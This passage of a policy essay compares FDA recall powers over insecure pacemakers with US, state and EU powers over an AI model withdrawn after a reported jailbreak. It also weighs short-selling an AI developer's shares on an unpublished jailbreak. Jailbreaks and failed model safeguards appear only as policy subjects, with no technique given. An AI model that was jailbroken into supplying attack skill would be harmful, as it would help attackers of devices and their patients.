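AI could also make old device flaws more dangerous. A jailbroken model might supply some of the skill that CISA thought a human attacker needed in 2017. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, because attackers could gain the most from those. If such a safeguard failed, an unpatched pacemaker could become easier to attack while its CVSS score stayed at 7.5.

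### Legal powers over deployed AI models

Section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The FDA must offer the manufacturer a hearing within 10 days, and can then require a recall. The Act also requires the agency to weigh a device's probable health benefits against its probable risks when judging whether it is safe and effective.

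A mandatory recall order can't require patients to give up their devices, which is sensible for implants. Manufacturers carry out most recalls without an order, as Abbott did with the pacemaker firmware.

No US agency has an equivalent law for chatbots. The June 2026 executive order's 30-day reviews are voluntary and give the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not released it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

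Even so, the government got Fable 5 withdrawn within a day of Amazon's warning, whereas the FDA took 137 days to confirm the first St. Jude flaw. Officials evidently had the power to stop a model, but they lacked a procedure requiring them to state the danger, hear the company's answer and consider what users would lose. Anthropic had asked for a law with such protections.

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

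- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to check companies' work. A July version, summarised by Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would have had a new under secretary of commerce license those organisations.
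- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the FDA's powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Under that standard, officials would have had to decide in June whether the jailbreak in Amazon's report was that dangerous. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic says, it is hard to see how the jailbreak could have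 met that standard.

Approval before release would have helped less. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon found the jailbreak afterwards. The FDA had likewise let St. Jude sell its devices before MedSec found the flaws. A regulator therefore needs powers that continue after a product goes on sale.

Other bills would change the balance differently. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

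States have moved faster than Congress. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

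These laws would usually not require a company to report a jailbreak that nobody had misused. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm. The definition in the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model, but not jailbreaks. The FDA, by contrast, acted on St. Jude's security flaws although it knew of no patient they had injured.

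The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty again focuses on serious harm, so an unused jailbreak may not qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite political disagreements, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

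The FDA's authority also covers AI in medical devices. Its 2025 draft guidance discusses corrupted training data, model theft and inputs that attackers design to cause errors, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. If a heart monitor and a general chatbot used the same model, the FDA could have authority over a flaw in the monitor but not the same flaw in the chatbot.

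### Betting against an AI company

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so someone who finds a flaw in its AI models can now copy MedSec's trade against a company that depends almost entirely on them. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for much longer, but they earn most of their revenue from advertising, which a jailbroken chatbot would barely affect.

No short sale of Anthropic based on a security flaw had come to light by early December. The prominent criticism from investors was about its finances. Steve Eisman, known for anticipating the US mortgage crisis, complained in October that Anthropic's prospectus left out the latest quarter, as 鲍 reported in *大空头Eisman质疑Anthropic"非常刻意"隐瞒最新财报，AI安全叙事遭遇信任危机*. A research firm valued Anthropic at just $150 billion when it was heading for a market value of up to $2 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Research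 Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026).

The trade would be risky because Anthropic's share price moves a lot for other reasons. It fell more than 10% on the second day of trading amid a wider sell-off of AI shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). That was about twice the fall in St. Jude's closing price on the day of the Muddy Waters report. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) records a further drop on 24 November, but Fortune reported them about 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

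Suppose the finder had shorted 1,000 shares at $83 on 24 November. A 5% fall, like St. Jude's, would have earned about $4,150 before fees. If the finder had held on until 4 December, the rise in the share price would have cost about $37,000, nine times as much. An experienced trader could reduce this risk by also buying shares in other AI companies, which would gain if the whole sector rose.

A large fund could still earn far more than any bounty pays. OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak is $50,000. If a stock fell 5%, a $1 million short position would earn that much, and a $100 million position would earn $5 million. A finder without much money would need a partner, as MedSec needed Muddy Waters.

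But an ordinary jailbreak probably wouldn't make Anthropic's shares fall by 5%. Anthropic has told the public to expect jailbreaks, and it can often respond to one without withdrawing the product. Muddy Waters, by contrast, could forecast a recall of devices that brought in nearly half of St. Jude's revenue. Investors in Anthropic have much more reason to fear another government suspension than a jailbreak. A short seller might therefore try to alarm officials, who would have to work out whether the warning was sincere, exaggerated or both.

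The trade would reward several things that a bounty doesn't:

- Like MedSec's fee, it would pay more when the danger sounded worse.
- It would pay more if Anthropic couldn't fix the problem quickly, since a prompt fix would reassure investors. Jailbreaks without a quick fix are the ones that most need an embargo.
- It could pay less if the same jailbreak worked on competitors' models, because investors would have less reason to sell Anthropic in particular. A finder who had bought competitors' shares to reduce the risk might even lose money by warning that they were vulnerable too.

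Bounties have their own bad incentives, since the vendor controls both payment and publication. A finder who shorts the vendor's shares doesn't need its approval to make money or publish. Short selling would be most useful when a company has ignored a serious private report. It would be much less useful with Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5, which already lets finders publish after agreeing on the timing.

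People who followed the St. Jude case disagreed about whether the short sale led to a faster repair. MedSec's Justine Bone believed that working with Muddy Waters and the government had helped push the company to act, according to Dark Reading's *Cardiac Implant Flaw Patched, But Holes Remain*. In the same article, the security specialist Dale Peterson saw nothing wrong with making money this way but said that researchers who did so should expect "blowback". The Christian Science Monitor suggested that the lawsuit and the unusual disclosure may have stifled the response. Nobody can know how quickly St. Jude would have acted on a private report, so the case is weak evidence that short selling gets flaws fixed sooner.

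An AI finder could also be in a worse legal position than MedSec, which owed St. Jude no duty of confidence and tested equipment it had bought or borrowed. Someone who joins Anthropic's weapons bounty signs an NDA, and US insider trading rules can treat a confidentiality agreement as creating a duty of trust. A participant who shorted the shares based on an unpublished jailbreak might therefore be breaking the law as well as the contract. An outsider without an NDA would face less risk of an insider trading case, but would probably have broken the model's terms of use to find the jailbreak. A capable finder who might want to trade would therefore have a reason to stay out of the bounty programme.
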